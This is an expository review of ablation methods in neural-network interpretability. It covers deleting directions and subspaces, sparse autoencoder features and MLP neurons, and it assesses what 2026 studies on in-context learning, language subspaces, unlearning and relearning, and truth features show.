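Suppose a network stores two numbers and a switch in the activation (a, b, s), where s is 1 if the prompt asks for a sum and 0 otherwise. Its output is s × (a + b). For 3 + 4, the activation is (3, 4, 1) and the output is 7. Removing the third coordinate, by setting it to 0, makes every sum come out as 0, as if the network could no longer add. But setting it to 1 for every input restores every correct answer, and a fixed value contains no information about the numbers. If the first coordinate is removed instead, the network outputs 4 for 3 + 4, and no fixed value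 for that coordinate can correct all the sums.

A useful check is to replace the deleted component with its average over prompts that call for the task. If performance returns, the direction was turning the ability on.

Researchers can also test whether an ability is gone by changing the prompt. If it is gone, the model should still fail when they reword the question, ask for a different answer format or add worked examples. For example, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), which studies models trained to forget particular facts, puts five question-and-answer pairs about the forgotten subject in the prompt and checks whether the model can then answer other questions about it.

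The most demanding check is to retrain the model on the ability. If a short period of training restores it, the model probably still had most of what it needed. Ideally, researchers would also measure how quickly a similar model that never had the ability learns it, and compare the two. An ablation applied while the model runs must stay on during this training, since switching it off would restore the ability immediately.

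### Variance and causal effect

Researchers looking for the directions behind an ability often start with those along which activations vary most. They subtract the average activation from each activation and compute the singular value decomposition of the results, which gives a list of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value. A direction's share of the variance is the square of its singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. The dominant direction in this sense is the one with the largest singular value.

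The direction with the most variance doesn't necessarily have the largest causal effect. Suppose one coordinate is 10 or −10 at random, another is 1 or −1, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of the second. Removing the first coordinate doesn't affect the answer, even though it has 99 percent of the variance, while removing the second leaves the network guessing.

Variance in real models can be just as concentrated in one direction. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction accounts for 93 percent of the variance at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, compared with 4 to 5 percent in versions of the network with random weights. After the final normalisation, just before the model predicts the next token, no direction accounts for more than 6 percent.

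*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90 percent of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions, which held about 95 percent of the variance, raised the model's perplexity to 3,441, equivalent to choosing evenly among 3,441 tokens. The low-variance directions therefore contain information that the model needs. The experiment never removed the high-variance directions, so it doesn't show that they are unimportant.

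The paper explains a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. But it reports that sensitivity is about the same for all 768 dimensions, which would make the high-variance directions the most important. The formula is a reasonable way to think about ablation, but these measurements don't explain the result.

A researcher can get a more relevant ranking by decomposing a matrix that involves the task, such as the covariance between activations and correct answers. The top singular vector is then the direction most strongly associated with the task, although that association is only a correlation.

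### Reading a rank curve

A rank curve plots accuracy against the number of directions removed, usually starting with the largest singular value. It needs a second curve for random directions and a line for chance. Tasks with different chance levels are easier to compare by the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

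If accuracy falls steeply and then levels off, a few directions account for most of the accuracy that this ablation can remove. A slow decline suggests that the ability depends on many directions, or that the ranking did not put the most important ones first. If accuracy stays flat at first, the first directions removed may be irrelevant, or the remaining ones may be able to replace them. If accuracy rises, the directions removed at that point were probably interfering with the task.

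The result also depends on how many directions are removed. On Jiang's permutation task, a small transformer lost 49 percent of its above-chance accuracy after 32 directions were removed and 97 percent after about 96. Removing random directions did little damage, so the whole accuracy curve is informative. On the bracket task, removing many random directions was also harmful, so only the early part of the curve is useful.

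### Learning to label images from examples

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, varied the number of directions removed in a test of in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. They showed Ministral 3 (3B), a model that reads images and text, a few pictures from each of three classes. The classes had made-up labels such as "Rud" and "Baz", so the model couldn't rely on knowing their names. It then had to label a new picture.

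The researchers trained a projection from the model's 3,072 dimensions to 128 that places pictures of the same class close together. They used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², to measure how many of these dimensions mattered. Each λ is the squared singular value of one direction in the projection. Ten equal values give a ratio of 10, and one value much larger than the rest gives a ratio near 1. At layer 16, where the projection worked best, the ratio was about 10.

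They then removed parts of this subspace from every token at that layer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Examples per class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 34.4% | 77.2% | 82.4% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| Top 15 directions removed | −7.1 | −10.8 | −12.9 | −12.0 | −10.6 |
| All 128 removed | −13.3 | −11.3 | −11.4 | −11.7 | −9.7 |
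| Directions 16 to 128 removed | −5.7 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| 128 random directions removed | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −2.2 |

de Senneville and colleagues write that removing the top 15 hurt more than removing all 128 with two to five examples per class, but their figures show this only for three to five. The differences are also small, at most 1.5 points. Removing directions 16 to 128 on their own helped slightly with two to five examples, which fits the researchers' suggestion that these directions work weakly against the top 15.

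Ablation weakened the ability without removing it. With three examples per class, accuracy fell from 82.4 to 69.5 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent, so the model lost 26 percent of its above-chance accuracy. With one example per class, accuracy started at about chance and fell to 21 percent when all 128 directions were removed. Losing the ability to compare pictures would only have left accuracy at chance, so the model must have either picked wrong labels more often than guessing would or written something other than the three labels.

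With three examples, removing the same 15 directions only from the tokens just before each label lowered the score by 0.9 points, compared with 12.9 when the researchers removed them everywhere. Later layers may copy the information back from other tokens.

Other tasks show more clearly what the directions do. With two examples, removing all 128 directions lowered accuracy by 11 points on another image-labelling test and by 17 points at judging whether an image and request were harmful. But accuracy rose by 6.5 points at judging whether two pictures matched and by 5.5 points at matching captions to pictures, so the model could evidently still see the images. The directions seem to help the model compare a new input with labelled examples, and that comparison can mislead it when the answer depends only on the new input. However, each of these tests had only about 200 questions, and accuracy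 on another caption-matching test fell by 2 points.

### Two subspaces for learning from text

Two other studies looked for the subspace that text models use to learn from examples. One found about 1,180 dimensions and the other about 70.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "a small guitar having four strings" and asked for the word, here "ukulele". With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B got 88 percent right. They looked for directions whose pattern across the objects stayed the same from the middle layers to the late ones. They then shuffled the objects separately at each layer and kept only the directions that matched across layers better than in 95 percent of the shuffles. This left about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions.

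To test whether the subspace was necessary, Xu and colleagues removed it and measured the log-probability of the correct word. At the most sensitive layers, it fell by more than 1, enough to lower a probability of 80 percent to below 30 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same rank had little effect. But performance "did not collapse entirely", and the damage was smaller when the prompt included more examples. They conclude that the model has some redundancy or can compensate in other ways.

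To test sufficiency, they instead deleted everything outside the subspace. The model performed almost as well as before at most layers. The subspace is therefore close to sufficient at those layers, but only partly necessary.

They also tried subspaces with 64 to 2,048 dimensions. The damage from ablation kept growing with rank, even past 1,180, while removing random directions had little effect even at 2,048. So directions beyond 1,180 still matter, but they are no longer shared across layers. The 1,180 figure may also depend on the test, because the data covered 1,854 different objects and a subspace needs many dimensions to tell so many words apart. The selected rank didn't grow with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter model had the smallest of the six.

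Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) used 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They found a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. They then copied the activations' component in this subspace from a run with consistent examples into a run without them.

| Component copied | Accuracy |
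|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| The entire activation | 65.5% |

Accuracy was 66.0 percent with consistent examples throughout, so the 73 dimensions closed 78.8 percent of the gap. In a separate test, the researchers copied a component from a prompt about one relation into a prompt about another. The model followed the first relation 58.8 percent of the time with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3 percent with a random subspace of equal rank, 3.3 percent with one from an unrelated task, and 2.5 percent without copying.

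These controls show that the subspace is specific, but not that it holds the rule. Tang and colleagues found the subspace by relating activations to the vectors that the output layer uses to score the correct answers, and they used it just two layers before the end of the network. By then, the component they copied may already have contained the answer.

To test whether the subspace was necessary, they added noise instead of deleting the subspace. Noise twice as long as a typical activation lowered accuracy to just over 20 percent when added inside the subspace, but only to about two thirds when added outside it. The comparison isn't fair because the subspace has 73 directions and the rest of the space has 4,023, so noise of the same total length is about seven times as strong along each direction inside the subspace. In another experiment, they added only the component outside the subspace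 to runs without examples. Accuracy reached 58 percent when that component came from 12 examples and 39 percent when it came from one, so the dimensions outside the subspace also contain something useful.

They checked whether the subspace captures the relation or the prompt's format. When they presented the same examples as symbols, questions or ordinary sentences, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.98 inside the subspace and 0.79 outside it. This is a good sign that the subspace doesn't just capture the format.

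### Removing language from a maths problem

The distinction between an ability and its format matters most in studies of multilingual models. Some researchers have proposed that information about a prompt's language interferes with reasoning, so weakening it should improve maths scores. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), using 250 maths problems in 11 languages. They built language subspaces in two ways, from the average activation for each language and from the differences between translations of the same problem.

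After the researchers removed either subspace, retrained probes could still identify the language with more than 99.7 percent accuracy in every setting. Removing ten directions based on the language averages did reduce the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal, to between 24 and 36 percent in three of the four models.

The theorem behind LEACE implies that removing ten directions is enough to linearly erase the distinction between 11 languages, but only on the data used to compute each language's average activation. Punglia and colleagues computed the averages on competition problems and tested the removal on grade-school problems, where the languages probably differ along other directions too.

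To test the effect on answers, the researchers edited the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it read the prompt. Even at full strength, the edits removed only 30 percent of the component in the middle layers. They also amplified it by 30 percent in the upper layers, which should help the model return to the right language.

| Edit | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
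| Ten directions, weaker edit | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit with the highest accuracy made the model switch languages in about a fifth of its answers, so it did harm if the answer also has to be in the right language. Editing one direction improved the combined score by 1.60 points, but the researchers chose that edit from 37 using the same problems they tested it on. They also cut answers off at 512 tokens, a limit that 79 percent of the unedited Telugu answers reached, so some of the changes in accuracy may reflect answer length.

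Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Replacing the worked examples and the answer cue with Chinese versions raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 points in nine other languages, but Qwen almost stopped answering in those languages. Another model, GLM-Z1, scored 74.6 percent and used the right language 97 percent of the time when the prompt had English examples and an explicit instruction to answer in the problem's language. With examples in the problem's language, it scored 70.8 percent and used the right language 94.5 percent of the time. So some of the apparent gain in reasoning can come from changing which language the model works in, without giving it a new ability.

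*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) similarly reports that adding one direction reliably changed the output language in several model families, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity, though the effect was strong in some settings.

### Facts that come back

Relearning has been tested most thoroughly for factual knowledge. Most of these are tests of unlearning, which trains a model's weights to make it forget particular facts, so they are only indirect evidence about removing directions while a model runs.

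In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget facts about cybersecurity. They then retrained it on 80 percent of those facts and tested it on the other 20 percent, choosing the two sets to share as little information as possible. If the model recovered the facts left out of retraining, it had probably never lost them.

One standard method, which pushes activations towards a random vector, lowered accuracy on a set of questions from 57.6 to 28.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Retraining raised accuracy to 54.6 percent, restoring almost all the knowledge even though the first result had looked like nearly complete removal.

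The researchers measured what happened along each direction with a recovery ratio, the share of the change from unlearning that retraining reverses. If unlearning lowers a component from 10 to 2 and retraining raises it to 9.2, the ratio is 0.9. Unlearning mostly changed the directions with the highest variance, and their ratios were often above 0.9. Low-variance directions recovered less. A simplified model of training gives a reason:

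recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. When one direction has recovered 95 percent of its change, a direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3 percent.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the high-variance directions from the activations when calculating the unlearning loss, so that training would change the other directions. This alone barely helped the standard method, and accuracy still returned to 53.9 percent. It helped more when combined with a technique that also removes dominant directions from the training gradients. With the best combination, accuracy was 25.9 percent after unlearning and 31.6 percent after retraining, and general knowledge scores hardly changed.

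This suggests that removing a high-variance direction from the weights could have a large effect at first and still be easy to undo. The first accuracy score alone isn't enough to tell how easily the effect can be undone.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also found that models fully recovered forgotten knowledge after brief training on a few relevant samples, but not after training on irrelevant ones. Training on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. Biology texts are unlikely to teach a model about computer attacks, so the unlearning had probably blocked access to both subjects in a similar way.

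### How close anyone has come to one direction

No experiment has shown that an ability depends on one direction alone. Deleting a sentiment direction removed most, but not all, of a model's advantage over chance at classifying film reviews. Studies of how models learn from examples removed or copied between 15 and about 2,000 directions, and in those that deleted a subspace, the models kept much of the ability.

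*SCALPEL* (2026) is the nearest attempt to remove abilities with a rank-1 edit, though it changed weights instead of activations. It trained small edits of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8 to disable abilities such as translation, common-sense reasoning and analogy. Rank-1 edits had the strongest effect on some tasks but were inconsistent across tasks, and rank-2 edits worked more reliably. The paper suggests that two dimensions are enough to disable most abilities.

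A rank-1 change to a weight matrix reads one direction and writes along another, and edits to several matrices can each use a different pair, so removing an ability this way doesn't show that it occupies one or two directions in the residual stream. Such an edit can also add a signal that disrupts the answer, which deleting a direction can't do. To show that one direction is necessary for an ability, researchers would have to delete only that direction and find that the model fails however they ask and is slow to relearn the ability.

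## What do sparse autoencoder features show?

Deleting a direction can show that a network uses information along it, but not which information. A sentiment direction, for example, might combine tone, topic and a few common adjectives, and perhaps only one of these affects the network's answer. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a direction into smaller parts, which they can remove separately.

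### How an SAE breaks up an activation

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer in a larger network. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients f, one for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is active when its coefficient is above zero. The decoder has a fixed direction dᵢ for each feature, and it adds these up in proportion to the coefficients:

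ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The result ĥ is the reconstruction, and e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero, such as a multiple of their sum. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term ties sparse autoencoder training to the network's behaviour. Even that term depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. The network may therefore not use a given feature, and ablation is one way to test whether it does.

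Suppose an SAE has the directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is h = (5, 4, 1). An encoder that fits these directions computes f₁ = 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2 and f₂ = 1.25 × 4 = 5. The reconstruction is 2d₁ + 5d₂ = (5, 4, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 1). The coefficient f₁ is 2 even though the component of h along d₁ is 5, because the second feature contributes the other 5 × 0.6 = 3.

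### Removing features

To ablate a set of features, a researcher subtracts their contributions from the activation:

h' = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

The sum covers only the chosen features. Removing the first feature in the example gives (5, 4, 1) − (2, 0, 0) = (3, 4, 1), which keeps both the second feature's contribution and the error.

Setting f₁ to zero, running the decoder and giving its output to the next layer gives that layer (3, 4, 0), which lacks the error as well as the feature. Any change in the network's behaviour could therefore come from the missing error instead of the missing feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, add the error back after decoding, which is equivalent to subtracting the chosen contributions.

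An SAE's reconstruction error can be much larger than the contributions of the features being ablated. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE whose error was about 46 percent as long as the original activation. Their most informative ablation removed 16 features and took away 5.7 percent of the activation's length. Substituting the reconstruction would have changed the activation about eight times as much as the ablation did.

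Removing a feature is also different from deleting its direction. Deleting d₁ from the example gives (0, 4, 1), because it also removes the second feature's 3 units along d₁. Feature ablation is more selective, but it depends on the encoder getting the coefficients right. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found that an SAE with the usual penalty underestimated them. Readjusting the coefficients of its active features to reduce the error raised them by 22.5 percent on average. When a coefficient is too low, subtracting the feature leaves part of its contribution behind. A TopK SAE showed no such bias.

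Random controls need extra care because most features are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Hoang and colleagues therefore matched their random features to the chosen ones by how often and how strongly they were active. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to find trigger words in a list and answer with the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine features of a TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine matched random features left it at 93.6 percent on average. The size of the effect also depends on the SAE. With a different type of SAE at the same layer, removing 25 features selected in the same way lowered accuracy only to 76.5 percent.

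### Which features make up a direction

To see which features a direction w depends on, a researcher can replace h with its reconstruction and error:

w·h = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b + w·e

Feature i's contribution to w·h is its coefficient times w·dᵢ, which measures how well the feature aligns with w. A feature with w·dᵢ = 0.5 contributes nothing on inputs where it is inactive, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.05 and a coefficient of 40 contributes 2.

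Even a large contribution doesn't show that the network uses the feature, because later layers may ignore what the probe reads.

### Truth features in Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues tested how far alignment with a probe predicts the effect on behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was the general truth direction, which keeps its sign in negated sentences. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last token of the prompt in layer 20.

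They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe, and again by sensitivity, which is how much a small change in fᵢ would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. They shared 22 of their top 200, far more than the 2.4 expected by chance, but the overall rank correlation was only 0.10.

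The researchers then removed different sets of 16 features. The shared features ranked high on both lists.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The full truth direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best-aligned features | 6.8% | 16% |
| Most sensitive features | 5.4% | 6% |
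| Random features | 0.7% | 0% |

The figures come from two sets of runs. In the other set, ablating the best-aligned features flipped 6.1 percent of answers. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the ablations didn't break the output format.

Removing the best-aligned features changed the probe's score more than removing the shared features did, but flipped only about half as many answers. The amount removed doesn't explain the smaller number of flips, because removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9 percent of the activation's length, compared with only 5.7 percent for the shared ones.

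The probe was still useful, as the features in the second row show. Tiwari and colleagues chose them by training a small set of weights to reproduce the probe's score from the products fᵢ(w·dᵢ), which account for how active each feature is. Removing these 16 features flipped almost as many answers as deleting the whole direction, though only three of them were among the 16 best-aligned features. Sensitivity alone was a poor guide, partly because the output can be sensitive to a feature that is rarely active.

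The shared features probably affect the answer partly through components at right angles to the truth direction. Removing them barely changed the component along that direction, and removing a larger set of 54 shared features flipped 27 percent of answers, more than deleting the whole direction did. The flip rates alone therefore don't establish Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that the shared features account for two thirds of the truth direction's effect.

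The advantage of shared features was also smaller when the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for 28 features that ranked high only for the probe. The random features are a weak control because they contributed little to the activations. All this evidence comes from one model, one layer and one SAE.

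Removing the shared features lowered the model's accuracy, measured against the facts, from 40 to 33 percent. Out of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supply evidence for "True", so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False".

Part of the imbalance arose because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, which left many more answers that could change to "False" than to "True". About 12 percent of its "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of its "False" answers.

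### Aligned features that never activate

A feature can match a concept's direction almost perfectly and still be inactive when the concept is present. Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions, and the network represented 22 of them. A well-trained SAE had a closely aligned feature for each of the 22. But two of these features never became active when their concept appeared alone, even though their cosine similarities with the concepts' directions were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

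The network stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along one axis. The SAE learned one feature for each such axis, and since coefficients can't be negative, the feature was active for only one of the two concepts. Bal's matching ignored the sign, so both concepts seemed to have a feature. Removing that feature has no effect when the other concept is present. Deleting the direction would remove both concepts, just as zeroing the dimension for red also damaged cyan in the colour network.

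In a poorer SAE, 3 of the 18 aligned features stayed inactive. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven had a closely aligned feature, and one of those stayed inactive. Seven features are too few to estimate how common the problem is. An easy check is to count how often a feature is active on the test inputs before interpreting an ablation that had no effect.

### Names in GPT-2

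Features can also be active and affect the output without being necessary. GPT-2 small can correctly complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Mary". Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE with 1,024 features on activations from 2,000 prompts like this. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the answer and much less active when it was the repeated name.

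Munigety measured the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right name and the wrong one. This gap averaged 3.71 with no features removed. Removing one name feature reduced it by an average of 0.67 when that name was the answer, and by almost nothing otherwise. Removing 15 name features together reduced the average gap to 3.33 and accuracy from 100 to 98.4 percent.

Munigety takes this as evidence that the network has redundant ways of finding the answer. Removing the features together is weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly respond to different names. When the answer is Mary, the features for Tom or Jane contribute little, so removing them as well makes little difference. A better test of redundancy would remove every feature that is active when Mary is the answer. The 15 name features explained only 31 percent of the variance in the activations, so other features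 could easily have encoded the same name.

Removing more selective features tended to reduce the gap less. The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it reduced the gap by only 0.34. For Jane, the ratio was 19 and the reduction was 1.16. Across ten features, a small sample, the correlation between the ratio and the reduction was −0.56.

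The effect also depended on the wording. When Munigety changed the prompts to sentences such as "it was Tom who handed a ball to", the same features were still strongly active, but removing one reduced the gap by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.89 on the original wording in the same test.

Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effect on the output often varies with context, even though its direction in the activations is fixed. They removed one feature at a time across many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Of 239 features linked to tasks such as copying and translation, only three changed the logits in a consistent direction. One likely reason is that a feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Consistent directions were rare even among features linked to which country a city is in, with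 25 out of 10,632.

### Features for individual languages

Language features gave a more selective result. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B that were active in every one of 100 sentences in a language. It discarded those that were just as reliably active on random token sequences, because such features probably respond to things like punctuation. This usually left fewer than five features per language.

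The researchers removed the two strongest features for a language at each layer. This made the model substantially worse at predicting text in that language but barely affected its predictions in other languages, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. The effect was generally larger in later layers. The researchers measured only prediction loss, so the result doesn't show that the model lost the language altogether.

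English was an exception, because removing two English features had almost no effect at most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that information specific to English is mixed with general concepts and spread over many features.

They deleted each feature's direction instead of subtracting fᵢdᵢ, so their ablation didn't depend on the encoder's coefficients. It also removed anything else that lay along those directions, which makes the lack of damage to other languages more impressive.

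### The feature that writes the opening words

An SAE can also show that a direction controls something narrower than its name suggests. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines questions that it can't answer. This behavior differs from refusing harmful requests, for which Joad and colleagues found features shared by many kinds of refusal. When Qwen declined a question, its response almost always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A probe on the activation just before the answer could predict whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer.

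Kazei used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to examine the probe's direction. Several features were associated with refusal, including ones for official language, politeness and apology. One of them, feature 2191, pointed towards the word "as" in both English and Chinese. It was active before every refusal, but also before 49 percent of wrong answers.

When Kazei added this feature's direction to the activation on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first word became one that begins a refusal every time. The probe's direction had to be about twice as strong to have the same effect. The apology feature had been active before 97 percent of refusals, but adding its direction never produced an apology.

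Only about a third of the forced openings led to an actual refusal. The model could begin "As of 2024" and then answer the question. Forcing it to start with the opening words, without changing any activations, led to refusals about as often. The feature therefore seems to control how the answer starts, and the rest of the answer follows from those words.

These are steering results, so they don't show that the feature is necessary for the opening words. The SAE also explained only half the variance in these activations, so other parts of the refusal signal may lie in the reconstruction error.

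### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may have no single feature that covers a whole concept. One reason is feature splitting, in which several specific features replace a general one. For example, an SAE may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole. Removing the comma feature then leaves the features for the other marks in place.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which the specific features share a direction but are active on different inputs. If four such features each cover a quarter of the inputs, they all align perfectly with the concept, but removing one leaves the concept in place on the other three quarters. Deleting their shared direction would remove the concept from all inputs.

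Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature that seems to represent female names and is active for "Mary" and "Jane", but not for "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages such gaps. Suppose a network represents "female name" along (1, 0) and "Lily" along (0, 1). Ignoring anything specific to Mary, the activation for "Mary" is (1, 0) and the activation for "Lily" is (1, 1). With one feature for each direction, "Lily" needs two active features, with coefficients that add up to 2. If the Lily feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone can reconstruct "Lily" with a coefficient of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours this solution.

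Removing the female-name feature now takes "Mary" to (0, 0) but leaves "Lily" at (1, 1), because the feature was inactive on "Lily". Later layers can still read from the activation that "Lily" is a female name. Deleting the direction (1, 0) would remove the information that the name is female from both activations.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) first described absorption and, according to Bal, found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't solve it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark in which increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every type of SAE. The increase also worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of features and has to reconstruct the activation from the smaller sets too. *C²R* (2026) proposes another remedy, a training penalty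 for spreading one concept over several features.

The number of features along a direction is also a poor guide to the direction's importance. Shi and colleagues describe a direction for which an ordinary SAE used 593 features, although changing it had no effect on the network's output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output used only two features for that direction.

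Because of splitting and absorption, finding that ablating one feature has no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. A stronger test is to remove every feature that responds to the concept and then refit a probe.

### Does the result depend on the SAE?

A feature that is easy to describe might still reflect the SAE more than the network. Shi and colleagues report tests of SAEs with some weights frozen at random values or with feature directions kept close to where they started. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of how well a written description predicts when a feature is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The restricted SAEs also did about as well as fully trained ones in one test of editing facts. But on the name task that GPT-2 solves, an SAE with random feature directions did much worse than trained ones, so a good description can't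 replace a test on the task itself.

If a feature belongs to the network, an SAE trained from another random seed should have a feature whose removal has the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. For each of three combinations of network, layer and SAE size, Li trained five SAEs and paired features across them by direction. Li then removed a feature and its partner in separate runs.

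If the two removals change the network's output by δ and δ', the ablation carries over when

‖δ' − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

This means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

None of the ablations transferred to SAEs with random feature directions, and none transferred when Li shuffled the pairs. The matches that passed are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

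Similar directions weren't enough. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 most similar pairs failed. The reason is that two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li measures how much the two contributions differ at the edited layer with

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With nearly identical directions (c = 0.99) and equal strengths (r = 1), but ρ = 0.8, the result is 0.42, well above the limit of 0.25. Applying that limit to this measure predicted the outcome wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Most failures therefore begin with what the two features contribute at the edited layer, before later layers process it.

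Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li replaced each partner with up to eight features from the other SAE, in case that SAE had split the original feature into several. For the smaller SAEs at layer 11 of DINOv2, this raised the number of ablations that carried over from 1,790 to only 1,795. A weighted combination of all the other SAE's features raised it to 1,852.

The test covered only vision networks, so the rates may differ for language models. The SAEs with the lowest rate were also the least sparse, averaging 552 active features per token, compared with 76 for those with the highest rate.

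If a feature's ablation result doesn't carry over to a second SAE, the original result still stands, because removing the feature's contribution changed the output. But the failure suggests that the feature is partly a product of the first SAE's training, so a researcher who wants to treat a feature as a unit of the network should repeat its ablation with another SAE.

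## What does ablating neurons show?

Neurons are part of the network itself, so everyone who ablates neuron 5,664 in layer 2 of a given model removes the same component, whereas two SAEs trained on the same network can divide its activations differently. Comparing neurons with a concept direction shows whether the direction's effect comes from a few parts of the network or from thousands.

### A neuron is a direction too

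Most neurons in a transformer are in its MLP blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, describe each neuron with two vectors. The key vector kᵢ determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector uᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream. For an input x, the neuron's activation is

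aᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

where σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, and the block's output is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

The list (a₁, a₂, …) is an activation, and each neuron is one of its coordinates. Setting the second neuron of (3, 5, 1) to zero gives (3, 0, 1). This operation is single-direction ablation with v = (0, 1, 0).

Unlike the residual stream, this list has preferred axes, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, you get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). Replacing these axes with others therefore changes what the network computes.

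Ablating a neuron subtracts aᵢuᵢ from the residual stream. Other neurons and attention heads can also write along uᵢ, and their contributions remain. Many neurons usually make small contributions to a concept direction v, each equal to aᵢ(uᵢ·v). If 20 neurons contribute 0.3 each, deleting the direction removes all 6 units, while ablating one neuron leaves 5.7. Superposition makes this likely, since a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't give each concept its own neuron.

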